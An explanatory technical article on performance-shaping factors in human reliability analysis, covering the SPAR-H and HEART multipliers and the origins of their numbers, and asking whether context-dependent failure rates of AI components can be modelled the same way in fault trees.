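# Performance-shaping factors and context-dependent AI failure rates

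## How operating conditions enter a failure probability

Performance-shaping factors (PSFs) are conditions that raise or lower the chance that a person fails at a task, such as too little time, a confusing display or inadequate training. The term comes from human reliability analysis, the branch of safety engineering that estimates how often people err in places such as nuclear control rooms. Analysts start from a base failure rate for a task and adjust it for the conditions. AI systems now do some of the same tasks, and their failure rates also change with conditions, such as the length of the input text, the wording of the instructions and the tools available. Engineers do not yet know whether they can express these effects as the human methods do, using multipliers of a base rate that stay the same from one task to the next.

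### A fault tree with an AI component

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how likely an accident is by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to it. It came to prominence in aerospace during the Apollo programme (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, 2025). The nuclear industry followed with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. An event tree starts from a mishap and traces the successes and failures that may follow it. To build a fault tree, the analyst names an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backward to the smaller failures that could produce it. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen to cause the event above them, and an OR gate joins failures that can each cause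 it alone.

A disturbance in a nuclear plant can set off far more alarms than the crew can read, and Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, discusses AI that would filter them. Suppose a plant installs such a filter, and the top event is that the crew misses a real equipment fault. This happens if the sensor fails to trigger an alarm, or if the filter hides the alarm and the operator also overlooks the fault on the raw displays. With invented failure probabilities of 0.0001 for the sensor, 0.02 for the filter and 0.1 for the operator, the AND gate gives 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, and the OR gate brings the total to about 0.0021 per fault.

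Those figures describe a quiet shift. During an alarm flood, the filter might miss one in ten important alarms, and the operator, with more to look at, might miss three in ten faults. The AND gate then gives a failure probability of 0.03, fifteen times the earlier figure, although the equipment is the same.

Using average miss rates for the year still gives the wrong failure probability. If one fault in twenty occurs during a flood, the filter's average miss rate is 0.024 and the operator's is 0.11, which multiply to about 0.0026. The correct figure is 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0034. The product of the averages is too low because the flood degrades the filter and the operator together. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that when a system fails only if human and AI both miss a hazard, even an AI of modest accuracy can cut the overall failure probability substantially.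 This requires their errors to be only weakly correlated, and a bad condition that affects both is a common way for errors to become correlated.

The analyst needs a failure probability for the specific operating conditions. The precision required depends on how much the safety claim relies on the AI. Bye contrasts the 94% rate of correct answers that AI engineers speak of with failure rates of around one in a million in nuclear process control. He accepts that a plant might still use the AI if the safety claim relies on conventional systems running in parallel. He leaves open whether analysts can examine the AI separately or must treat human and AI as one system, but he sees no reason to give up probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

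### Base rates, multipliers and odds

To estimate the probability that the human operator in the tree makes an error, analysts start with standard values and modify them with a set of context factors. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) identifies this pattern in the best-known methods. SPAR-H multiplies base rates by eight factors, HEART pairs generic task types with error-producing conditions, and CREAM uses common performance conditions together with modes of control. The analyst classifies the task, takes the method's nominal error rate for it, rates the conditions, and adjusts the rate to get a human error probability (HEP). If the nominal rate is 0.001 and the multiplier for severe time pressure is 10, the HEP under severe time pressure is 0.01.

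Using multipliers reduces the number of values that have to be estimated. Eight conditions with three levels each make 6,561 combinations, too many to test individually. If each condition has its own multipliers and they combine by a known rule, one base rate and sixteen multipliers (two per condition) cover every combination.

Multiplying a probability, however, can give a result above 1, which is impossible for a probability. Odds avoid this problem because they have no upper limit. The odds of failure are the probability of failure divided by the probability of success, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The alarm filter's miss rate of 0.02 corresponds to odds of 0.02/0.98, or about 0.020. At a miss rate of 0.10, the odds are 0.10/0.90, or about 0.111. The flood therefore multiplied the probability of a miss by 5 and the odds by 5.44, which is the odds ratio. The odds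 ratio stays close to the ratio of probabilities when failures are rare.

Multiplying the failure probability and applying an odds ratio give different results when failures are common. If a harder task has a failure rate of 0.30 on a quiet shift, a multiplier of 5 would raise it to 1.5, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. An odds ratio of 5.44 would raise it to 0.70.

| Case | Probability of failure | Odds | Log-odds |
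|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, quiet shift | 0.02 | 0.020 | −3.89 |
| Filter, alarm flood | 0.10 | 0.111 | −2.20 |
| Harder task, quiet shift | 0.30 | 0.429 | −0.85 |
| Harder task, same odds ratio applied | 0.70 | 2.333 | 0.85 |

On the log-odds scale, the flood adds about 1.69 in both cases. The amounts are equal because of the arithmetic, and only data can establish whether a real condition shifts an easy task and a hard one equally on this or any other scale.

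### What an AI component is, and when it fails

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text and produces new text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prompt is the text the model is given to work from. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an agent as an AI system that accomplishes tasks by interacting with the world autonomously, for instance by browsing websites or running code. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions. An AI component is a trained model, together with its prompt, tools, scaffold and settings, that does a defined task inside a larger system, so two plants that run the same model with different prompts have different components.

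A component fails on a run when the run does not meet a criterion fixed beforehand. For the alarm filter, the criterion might be that the output omits no alarm on the plant's safety list. The criterion is fixed beforehand because people tend to mark fluent output generously when the criterion is set afterwards. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses the software engineer's term "oracle" for the procedure that decides whether a failure occurred. Zhao warns that the oracle can be wrong, most easily where the requirement is a matter of taste, such as the tone of an email.

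Zhao also gives the formula that connects failures to conditions of use. P(x) is how often input x occurs in operation, and O(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure on demand is the sum of O(x) × P(x) over all inputs. The frequencies P(x) make up the operational profile, the mix of tasks and conditions that a system meets in use. Two users of identical software can therefore have different failure rates. The filter would miss 6% of faults at a plant where half of them occur during alarm floods, compared with 2.4% at the plant described above. Zhao's simplified case assumes a fixed response to each input, but a language model may answer the same input differently on different runs, so for these systems O(x) is better read as a probability between 0 and 1.

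That change affects what a base rate means. A component that fails on 10% of runs may fail one time in ten on every task, or every time on one task in ten. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) stresses that agent outcomes depend on both the task and the particular run. Repeated runs of an unchanged agent can separate the two. Most benchmarks report only pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) object in *Beyond pass@1* that this measures capability, while users in production need repeated success.

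*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of no failure across the next n tasks, each drawn independently from the operational profile. With a failure rate of 0.02, the chance of completing 100 such tasks without a failure is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. The definition excludes long agent workflows, which now attract much of the interest in agents, because memory and tool use link each task to the one before.

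### What AI risk models lack

Researchers have begun to adapt PRA to AI, though mostly at a higher level than component failure rates. In the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues, an assessor traces causal pathways from features of an AI system, such as its capabilities and domain knowledge, to harms in society. For each pathway, the assessor estimates likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, and records the assumptions behind the estimates. Coarse bands are sensible for novel catastrophes with no track record, but they are of little help to the owner of the alarm filter, because a condition that triples a failure rate can leave it in the same band.

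They give two reasons for avoiding point probabilities. The first is that an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their known failure rates, but cannot do the same with a neural network. This is a reason not to derive a component's failure rate from its internal structure, but anyone can still measure the rate from outside, on a defined task. The second reason is harder to rebut. Fine-tuning and new releases keep changing the decision logic, so a rate measured in March may not describe the component in use in June, and an advanced system may fail in ways that no one listed.

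Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, find that the field lacks more basic things, including a consensus on what counts as "state of the art" risk modelling, which the code of practice for the EU's AI Act tells developers of the most advanced models to use. Classical PRA assumes that analysts can list the failure modes in advance, which they cannot do for general-purpose systems in open-ended settings. Present methods also cannot handle the number of variables involved or the interactions between them. Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one event depends on others, could express such interactions, but they need numerical estimates, and experts find it hard to give well-calibrated ones. The workshop report concentrates on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but the lack of numbers is just as much a problem for a system that screens documents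 in an insurance office.

### Proposals to give AI its own factors

Most recent work that combines language models with human reliability analysis uses the models to do the analysis. The three papers described here all still analyse the reliability of humans. In *From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025), Claude Opus 4.1 wrote two nuclear accident scenarios and then analysed the operators' likely errors with a standard method. Two experts found that it had left out required steps and mixed terms from different methods. *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) proposes limiting the model to one method step at a time and stopping it where evidence is missing. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao and Tong, 2026) uses language-model agents to simulate operator crews.

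A second line of work treats the AI as a condition that affects the human. Skogstad and colleagues consider fitting AI into existing factors such as software quality or training, and conclude that new task types and context factors would be ideal. The reference page *Performance Shaping Factors* suggests some, including the reliability of the AI's advice and how well the operator's trust matches that reliability. Its companion *Report 5* adds that event trees need a branch for whether the AI's recommendation is correct. That branch requires the AI's own failure probability in the situation at hand, but according to the page, all its values were illustrative as of April 2026.

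Few proposals apply PSFs to the machine itself. The closest comes from Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, a study of driverless cars and the remote operators who assist them. They look for a counterpart to each human factor in the driving system. Attention becomes the allocation of computing resources. Fatigue and impairment become degraded sensors and shortages of energy, memory or processing capacity. For experience and training, they propose a new factor, "system maturity", which covers the data the system has encountered, its test results and the range of conditions it is certified for. The mapping is qualitative and has no multipliers, and they acknowledge that validation remains a challenge.

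Ezell and colleagues also borrow from human factors to explain incidents after they happen. They sort causes into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as tools and information, and cognitive errors. In one of their examples, a customer-support agent usually gives accurate advice, but gives generic advice when a request limit blocks its access to the order history. The request limit is a performance-shaping factor, though they don't call it one or quantify its effect.

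The unsigned web page *Probability Priors* gives general language models an accident rate of about 9% and agents about 20%, then multiplies these rates by 0.5 to 4 for task complexity and by 0.5 to 5 for the sensitivity of the domain. It describes most of these values as extrapolations. The multiplication can also produce impossible probabilities. An agent on a very complex, safety-critical task gets 0.20 × 4 × 5, or 400%. The domain multiplier also seems to confuse how severe a failure is with how often it happens, since a model does not misread a sentence more often merely because the sentence comes from a hospital.

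As of December 2026 there appears to be no published method that gives AI components measured base rates together with measured multipliers. Interest in the underlying question is growing all the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which takes its categories from safety-critical industries, includes among the things to measure how performance degrades as operating conditions vary. Measurements of that kind would justify a multiplier only if they passed three tests:

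1. Can anyone measure a base rate? There must be a defined component, a defined task and a fixed reference condition, and a second team that repeats the measurement should get about the same figure.
2. Is the condition effect stable across tasks and models? If longer documents triple the failures of one model and leave another untouched, the tripling is a fact about the first model, and an analyst cannot carry it over to a third.
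3. Is there a known rule for combining effects? If a long document doubles the odds of failure and a missing tool triples them, the analyst has to know whether the two together multiply the odds by six, by something less because they cause the same failures, or by far more.

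## SPAR-H: eight factors that multiply two base rates

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) uses only two base rates, eight factors and a rule for combining them. Researchers at what is now Idaho National Laboratory developed it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and released the first version in 1995. This section describes the version in *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman et al., 2005).

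The developers of SPAR-H wanted a quicker method than THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann published as a handbook in 1983. An analyst using THERP looks up the task in long tables with entries such as misreading a digital indicator or choosing the wrong valve. This takes considerable training, and a new task may not match any entry. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) explains that SPAR-H reduced the list of tasks to two broad types and moved the detail into the factors.

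### From a task to a probability

The analyst first decides whether the task is diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting confusing readings to deciding to act, and has a nominal error rate of 0.01. Action means carrying out a decision, for example by pressing a button, and has a nominal error rate of 0.001. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) tells analysts to include both unless they can justify leaving one out, because operators rarely act without some thought.

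The analyst then rates the eight factors. A factor gets a rating other than nominal only if the analyst knows enough to judge it and it has a significant influence on failure in this situation. A missing procedure, for instance, counts as nominal if its absence makes no difference to the task. These are the multipliers on the 2005 worksheets:

| Factor | Level | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
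| Available time | Inadequate | HEP = 1 | HEP = 1 |
| | Barely adequate | 10 | 10 |
| | Extra | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | Expansive | 0.01 (0.1 to 0.01 at low power or shutdown) | 0.01 |
| Stress | Extreme | 5 | 5 |
| | High | 2 | 2 |
| Complexity | High | 5 | 5 |
| | Moderate | 2 | 2 |
| | Obvious diagnosis | 0.1 | – |
| Experience and training | Low | 10 | 3 |
| | High | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Procedures | Not available | 50 | 50 |
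| | Incomplete | 20 | 20 |
| | Available but poor | 5 | 5 |
| | Diagnostic or symptom-oriented | 0.5 | – |
| Ergonomics and displays | Missing or misleading | 50 | 50 |
| | Poor | 10 | 10 |
| | Good | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit | HEP = 1 | HEP = 1 |
| | Degraded | 5 | 5 |
| Work processes | Poor | 2 | 5 |
| | Good | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Each factor also has a nominal level, with a multiplier of 1. The analyst uses the same multiplier when there is too little information to rate a factor, which is convenient but can hide a bad condition.

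The available time factor compares the time the crew has with the time the task needs. Time is barely adequate when the two are equal and nominal when the crew has a little to spare. Low experience means less than six months of relevant experience or training, although Whaley and colleagues warn against treating six months as a firm rule. Their examples of high stress include unexpected alarms and a loud, continuous noise that makes it hard to concentrate.

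The SPAR-H guidance also warns repeatedly against double counting. A complicated action takes longer, so an analyst might penalise it under both complexity and available time. The guidance advises choosing whichever factor mainly drives failure, such as time if the crew has only five minutes to act, or complexity if the crew faces several malfunctions and contradictory readings at once. The analyst should penalise both only if each would cause trouble by itself.

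After rating the factors, the analyst multiplies the nominal rate by each factor's multiplier. Suppose an operator has to work out which pump has failed and then close a valve. Stress is high throughout, and the diagnosis is moderately complex. The HEP for diagnosis is 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04, and the HEP for action is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. Adding them gives 0.042 for the whole task. The sum slightly overstates the risk because it counts twice the cases in which both parts fail, and an analyst should subtract the product of the two HEPs when the total is close to 1.

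If the same crew could make another error later in the accident, the analyst considers whether the first error makes the second more likely. Whaley and colleagues expect this when the crew misunderstands the plant in the same way during both tasks, but they see no reason to assume it just because one task follows the other.

The last step applies a suggested minimum of 0.00001. An action with expansive time and a highly experienced operator gets 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.000005, which is then raised to the minimum. Whaley and colleagues justify this minimum by noting that heart attacks kill men in their forties at a rate of about one in a million per hour. An HEP of one in a million would therefore leave out a cause of failure about as likely as all the causes it includes combined. At probabilities below the minimum, the factors can't cover all the other unlikely causes of failure.

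### How the adjustment changes the odds

Multiplying can push an HEP above 1. On the 2005 worksheets, an analyst who has rated three or more factors as negative, meaning that their multipliers are above 1, has to replace the simple product with this formula:

HEP = N × F / (N × (F − 1) + 1)

N is the nominal rate and F is the product of all the multipliers. The formula looks like an arbitrary cap, but it has a simple meaning, which appears when one works out the probability of success, 1 − HEP. Over the same denominator, its numerator is N × (F − 1) + 1 − N × F, which simplifies to 1 − N. Dividing the probability of failure by the probability of success cancels the denominator:

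HEP / (1 − HEP) = F × N / (1 − N)

The left side is the odds of failure under the rated conditions, and N / (1 − N) is the odds of failure at the nominal rate, so the adjustment multiplies the nominal odds by F. For a diagnosis task, the nominal odds are 1 to 99. If F is 200, they become 200 to 99, a probability of 200/299, or 0.67. On the log-odds scale, each factor adds the logarithm of its multiplier, as in logistic regression, a standard way of estimating such effects from data.

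SPAR-H applies multipliers to the probability of failure when one or two factors are negative, and to the odds when three or more are. Misleading displays have a multiplier of 50, which raises the HEP for diagnosis from 0.01 to 0.50 when applied to the probability, but only to 0.34 when applied to the odds.

### A worse situation with a better score

The switch between scales can make a worse situation look safer. Suppose an operator with four months of experience has just enough time to diagnose a fault. Barely adequate time and low experience each have a multiplier of 10, so the HEP is 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1.0, which means failure is certain.

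If the operator must also work through a loud, continuous noise, an analyst can rate it as high stress, with a multiplier of 2. This is not double counting, because the noise is unrelated to the time available or the operator's training. The operator now has three negative factors, so the adjustment applies and the HEP falls to 0.67. An engineer using SPAR-H to decide whether to silence the noise would find that silencing it raises the estimated HEP from 0.67 to 1.0.

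Whaley and colleagues apply the adjustment whenever the product exceeds 1, regardless of how many factors are negative, but the flaw remains. With two factors, the product is exactly 1.0, so it isn't adjusted. With the noise added, the product is 2.0, which the formula reduces to 0.67. As the product increases, the estimate rises to 1.0, drops to about 0.5 as soon as the product passes 1, and then rises again.

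Applying the odds formula from the first factor onward would remove the reversal:

| Conditions for a diagnosis task | F | HEP under either SPAR-H rule | HEP with the odds formula throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely adequate time | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Low experience as well | 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| High stress as well | 200 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Moderate complexity as well | 400 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The values in the last column at least rise as conditions get worse, but only observations of novices could establish whether a novice with no time to spare fails half the time or every time.

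The flaw probably does little harm in nuclear work. Under the 2005 rule, a third factor with a multiplier of 2 lowers the estimate only if the first two have pushed it above about 0.5. Whaley and colleagues expect that once an accident has begun, typical HEPs will be between 0.1 and 0.0001, where the two scales nearly agree. AI components can have much higher base rates, at which the scales diverge. Anyone who borrows the method for AI would have to choose one scale at the start and keep to it.

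### Where the multipliers came from

Most of the numbers in SPAR-H are older than the method. Boring and Blackman trace the nominal rate for diagnosis to a THERP estimate for control-room staff who have 30 minutes to diagnose an abnormal event. The rate for action comes from several THERP entries of 0.001 and from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which gave the same value for the chance of operating a switch by mistake.

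The multipliers for available time come from the same THERP table as the diagnosis rate. In that table, the estimated chance that the crew fails to diagnose the event is 1.0 within the first minute, 0.1 within 20 minutes, 0.01 within 30 minutes, 0.001 within an hour and 0.0001 within a day. Dividing the last four figures by the 30-minute figure, which is taken as nominal, gives multipliers of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The developers then replaced minutes since the alarm with time relative to what the task needs, and used the same multipliers for actions.

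The multipliers for complexity come from THERP's estimates of how often operators fail to respond correctly to simultaneous alarms. The HEP is 0.0001 for one alarm, 0.001 for three, 0.002 for four and 0.005 for six. Taking three alarms as the nominal case gives multipliers of 0.1 for one alarm, 2 for four and 5 for six. These estimates correspond to action tasks in SPAR-H, but the developers applied the ratios to diagnosis too. The 0.1 multiplier for an obvious diagnosis is therefore based on an estimate for action tasks, even though SPAR-H uses it only for diagnosis.

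Boring and Blackman acknowledge that a THERP value usually matches either diagnosis or action, but not both. In the 1995 version, the developers filled the gap by giving both the same multipliers. This assumes that a condition has the same proportional effect on different tasks, which an analyst of AI components would need to establish. The assumption fails the one check that THERP allows. In THERP, extreme stress multiplies the HEP for step-by-step actions by 5, but the HEP for diagnosis under extreme stress is 0.25, which is 25 times SPAR-H's nominal rate. SPAR-H uses the multiplier of 5 for diagnosis too, which gives an HEP of only 0.05. Boring and Blackman defend this as a compromise, since there is little data on extreme stress and researchers can't ethically put people through it.

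For missing procedures, the choice of source mattered even more. One THERP table suggests that people checking someone else's work are twice as likely to err without written materials. The 1995 version of SPAR-H used a multiplier of 10. The 2005 version uses 50, based on another THERP entry (HEP 0.05) that the developers had earlier matched to poor procedures. The multiplier could thus have been 2, 10 or 50, depending on which entry the developers thought most similar.

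The developers had even less evidence on fitness for duty. They found little about degrees of unfitness, so in 1995 they chose a deliberately cautious multiplier of 25. The revised method treats an unfit operator as certain to fail and gives degraded fitness a multiplier of 5, slightly above the value in HEART. The developers reasoned that a crew that communicates badly resembles one without training or procedures, so they gave poor crew dynamics the same multiplier, 10. They later widened this factor into work processes, taking the value for poor processes from HEART and the value for good ones from CREAM. Agreement between the three methods on these factors would therefore not be independent confirmation.

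Among the multipliers that lower the HEP, those for extra time, expansive time and an obvious diagnosis correspond to THERP entries. Symptom-oriented procedures let a crew keep the plant safe without knowing exactly what has gone wrong, and the developers extrapolated their multiplier from the harm that bad procedures do. Boring and Blackman describe the improving multipliers as conservative, with a negligible effect on the HEP, which is fair for a multiplier of 0.8 but not for expansive time, which lowers the HEP a hundredfold. Whaley and colleagues write in the official guidance that crediting symptom-oriented procedures lowers the HEP by a factor of 10, but the worksheet multiplier of 0.5 only halves it.

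Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the method does not guarantee valid HEPs and that the underlying data may not behave multiplicatively. They add that the factors may not be independent, a problem that Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022) examine in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*.

### Changes proposed for the petroleum industry

Norwegian researchers came across these weaknesses when they tried to adapt SPAR-H for oil and gas operations. Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, reviewed research on six of the factors, read analyses from the industry and interviewed consultants who had used the method. They offered the following changes as a basis for discussion rather than a finished revision:

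| SPAR-H factor | Proposed definition | Proposed multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Includes time pressure | 50 for extreme pressure, 10 for high or moderate, 0.1 for extra time |
| Stress | Only "threat stress", the fear of harm | HEP = 1 if the operator's life is in immediate danger; lower levels not yet set |
| Experience and training | Practice on the task or scenario | HEP = 1 if training does not match the task, 50 for none, 10 for little, 0.5 for extensive |
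| Procedures | Quality and use together | HEP = 1 if strongly misleading, 50 if absent or unused, 20 if poor |
| Fitness for duty | Only fatigue | HEP = 1 if extreme, 5 if high, 1.3 for a night shift |
| Work processes | Two factors: attitudes to safety, and teamwork | For each: HEP = 1 if extremely poor, 50 if poor, 10 if partly poor, 0.5 if good |

Many of the changes deal with overlap between factors. SPAR-H puts time pressure under stress, although it usually comes from a shortage of available time, which is a separate factor. An earlier study by Boring found a correlation of 0.67 between analysts' ratings of the two factors for diagnosis. Procedures are also split between two factors, one for their quality and one for their use, so the multiplier for an action is 50 if the crew has no procedure but only 5 if the crew ignores the one it has. Laumann and Rasmussen see no reason for the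 difference, since the crew works without a procedure either way. They also drop the credit for good procedures, which they regard as the normal standard in a high-risk industry.

Other changes concern the sizes of the multipliers. The new value of 50 for extreme time pressure comes from an HEP of 0.5 within 10 minutes, an entry in THERP's time table that the SPAR-H developers had left out. Laumann and Rasmussen found no explanation for the omission. They considered the multiplier of 0.01 for expansive time very optimistic and the multiplier of 10 for low experience too small for such an important factor. They would measure experience by how often operators had performed or practised the task, because studies of job performance show that time in the job is a poor indicator.

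Fatigue has the clearest link to measurements. A review of shift-work studies that controlled for other differences between shifts found 27.9% more incidents on night shifts than on morning shifts. This supports a multiplier of about 1.3, much smaller than most of those on the SPAR-H worksheets. The incidents came from shift work in general, though, and fatigue may affect control-room diagnosis more or less strongly.

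The multiplier of 50 for poor teamwork has no such support. Laumann and Rasmussen cite research showing that conflict within a team is correlated with worse performance, but we can't tell from a correlation how many times more often the team fails. They wanted experts to set the final multipliers after reviewing the literature, so the values would still depend partly on judgement, although with newer evidence than THERP's. Larger multipliers would also make the choice of scale matter more. Poor teamwork and poor attitudes to safety together would multiply the nominal rate for diagnosis by 2,500, giving an HEP of 0.96 on the odds scale but an impossible 25 on the probability scale.

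## HEART: task types and error-producing conditions

HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique) has nine base rates and 38 conditions, compared with two base rates and eight conditions in SPAR-H. Jerry Williams outlined it in 1985 while working for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board. He wanted a quick method that would suit any industry. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) reports that analysts have used it in nuclear power, chemicals, aviation, rail and medicine.

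### Nine types of task

An analyst using HEART does not have to break a task into steps. The analyst compares it with nine general descriptions, picks the closest and takes its nominal error rate. Chandler, Chang and colleagues (2006), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, a guide for NASA, give these rates with their 5th and 95th percentile bounds:

| Type | Task | Nominal rate | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
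| A | Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 | 0.35–0.97 |
| B | Changing or restoring a system's state in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 | 0.14–0.42 |
| C | Complex, needing a lot of understanding and skill | 0.16 | 0.12–0.28 |
| D | Fairly simple, done quickly or with little attention | 0.09 | 0.06–0.13 |
| E | Routine, well practised and quick, needing little skill | 0.02 | 0.007–0.045 |
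| F | Changing or restoring a system's state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.0008–0.007 |
| G | Very familiar routine, done several times an hour by a highly trained and motivated person with time to correct errors | 0.0004 | 0.00008–0.009 |
| H | Responding to a system command with help from an automated system that interprets the situation accurately | 0.00002 | 0.000006–0.0009 |
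| M | Anything that fits no other description | 0.03 | 0.008–0.11 |

The highest error rate HEART assigns to a task type is 27,500 times the lowest, whereas SPAR-H's two rates differ by a factor of ten. The choice of task type can therefore matter more than any error-producing condition. Chandler and colleagues rate HEART's reproducibility as low because two analysts may pick different types for the same task.

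This nearly happened when Aceves-Gonzalez, Caro-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the impact of label design*, asked eight experienced nurses to assess giving intravenous drugs in a neonatal intensive care unit. Some nurses suggested type C, because staff on such a unit may lack motivation or the time to correct an error. In the original table, the rate for C is 400 times the rate for G. The nurses chose G and accounted for the lack of time and motivation when they rated the error-producing conditions.

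### Why every condition makes errors more likely

The term in HEART for PSFs is error-producing conditions. Each has a maximum multiplier, which applies when the condition is at its worst. The list below condenses the wording in Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2021), *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*.

| Maximum multiplier | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 17 | Unfamiliarity with an important but rare or new situation |
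| 11 | Too little time to detect and correct errors |
| 10 | Low signal-to-noise ratio |
| 9 | Information or features that are too easy to suppress or override |
| 8 | Spatial and functional information that is hard to take in; operator and designer picture the system differently; no obvious way to reverse an action |
| 6 | Information overload; having to unlearn a technique and apply an opposite one |
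| 5.5 | Having to transfer specific knowledge between tasks without loss |
| 5 | Ambiguous performance standards |
| 4 | Perceived risk differs from real risk; poor feedback; no clear and prompt confirmation of an action |
| 3 | Inexperience; poor information from procedures or other people; little or no independent checking |
| 2.5 | Conflict between immediate and long-term goals; no second source to check information against |
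| 2 | Education that does not match the task; incentives to use more dangerous procedures |
| 1.8 | Little chance to exercise mind and body outside the job |
| 1.6 | Unreliable instruments; judgements beyond the operator's ability; unclear responsibilities |
| 1.4 | No way to track progress; risk of exceeding physical limits; a task with little meaning |
| 1.3 | High emotional stress |
| 1.2 | Ill health; low morale; inconsistent displays and procedures |
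| 1.15 or less | Hostile environment (1.15); long inactivity or monotony (1.1 for the first half hour, then 1.05 per hour); disrupted sleep (1.1); pace set by others (1.06); each surplus team member (1.03); age (1.02) |

None of HEART's 38 error-producing conditions lowers the error rate. Bell and Holroyd explain that the nominal rate describes the task under perfect conditions, so real conditions can only raise it. In SPAR-H, the nominal level is closer to ordinary conditions, so multipliers can be below 1. An analyst using HEART can show the benefit of an improvement only by reducing or removing a penalty. For example, a clearer display removes some or all of the penalty for poor feedback.

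The task types do not fit this premise well. Working without procedures (type B) or with little attention (type D) is already an imperfect condition, and type A already includes both unfamiliarity and haste. An analyst who also applied the full multipliers for unfamiliarity and time shortage to a type A task would get 0.55 × 17 × 11, or about 103. HEART caps the probability at 1, but the double counting that Bell and Holroyd warn about is still an error when the result is below 1.

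### Applying part of a multiplier

Conditions are seldom as bad as they can be, so the analyst chooses a number from 0 to 1 for each, called the assessed proportion of affect. The method then applies only part of the multiplier:

effect = (multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1

A multiplier of 1 changes nothing, so the formula scales only the part above 1. With a proportion of 0.5, time shortage has an effect of (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6. The HEP is the nominal rate multiplied by all the effects.

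Suppose an operator has to return a pump to service after maintenance by following a procedure, which is a type F task with a nominal rate of 0.003. Two analysts agree that five conditions apply, but the second consistently chooses proportions 0.3 higher than the first. The proportions here are invented:

| Condition | Maximum | First analyst's proportion | Effect | Second analyst's proportion | Effect |
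|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time shortage | 11 | 0.2 | 3.00 | 0.5 | 6.00 |
| Poor feedback | 4 | 0.3 | 1.90 | 0.6 | 2.80 |
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.80 | 0.7 | 2.40 |
| Unclear responsibilities | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.8 | 1.48 |
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.8 | 1.24 |
| Product of effects | | | 15.3 | | 74.0 |
| HEP | | | 0.046 | | 0.22 |

The first analyst expects about one failure in 22 attempts and the second more than one in five. Their disagreement about time shortage alone accounts for a factor of two, and their smaller disagreements widen the gap to a factor of nearly five. For the same task type and the same five conditions, the HEP can range from 0.003 to 0.82, depending on the proportions. It reaches 0.82 when every proportion is 1.

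Another problem is that high base rates can push the calculated error probability above 1, where HEART caps it. For a type C task, the first analyst's effects give 0.16 × 15.3, or about 2.5. Training the operator until inexperience no longer applied would lower the product to about 1.4, but the capped result would still be 1, so the training would appear to have no effect. HEART avoids SPAR-H's reversal, in which a worse situation gets a better score, but it cannot distinguish between sets of conditions that all exceed the cap.

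Aghaei and colleagues identify the proportion as HEART's weak point because the method gives little concrete help in choosing it. Other researchers have tried to address this with fuzzy logic, which represents vague judgements as ranges, and with structured comparisons between conditions. Aghaei and colleagues add a rating of how confident each expert is. These techniques may combine expert opinions more carefully, but they don't measure how strongly a condition affects the task.

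The hospital study has the same limitation. Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues asked the nurses to choose proportions for two sets of drug labels, one with look-alike designs and one redesigned to make the drugs easier to tell apart. The estimated HEP was more than 40% lower with the new labels. The researchers didn't count medication errors, so that figure reflects the nurses' opinions of the labels after handling them.

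### The evidence for the multipliers

Williams had little published data to work with in the 1980s. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) checked the multipliers against newer research. They searched some 25,000 papers, abstracts and internet sources and found only 180 usable papers. To be usable, a study had to include the error-producing condition as an identifiable factor in an experiment, test at least ten people under each version of it, use participants who resembled the working population, and report errors. Bell and Williams rejected reaction times because converting them into error rates would have required further assumptions.

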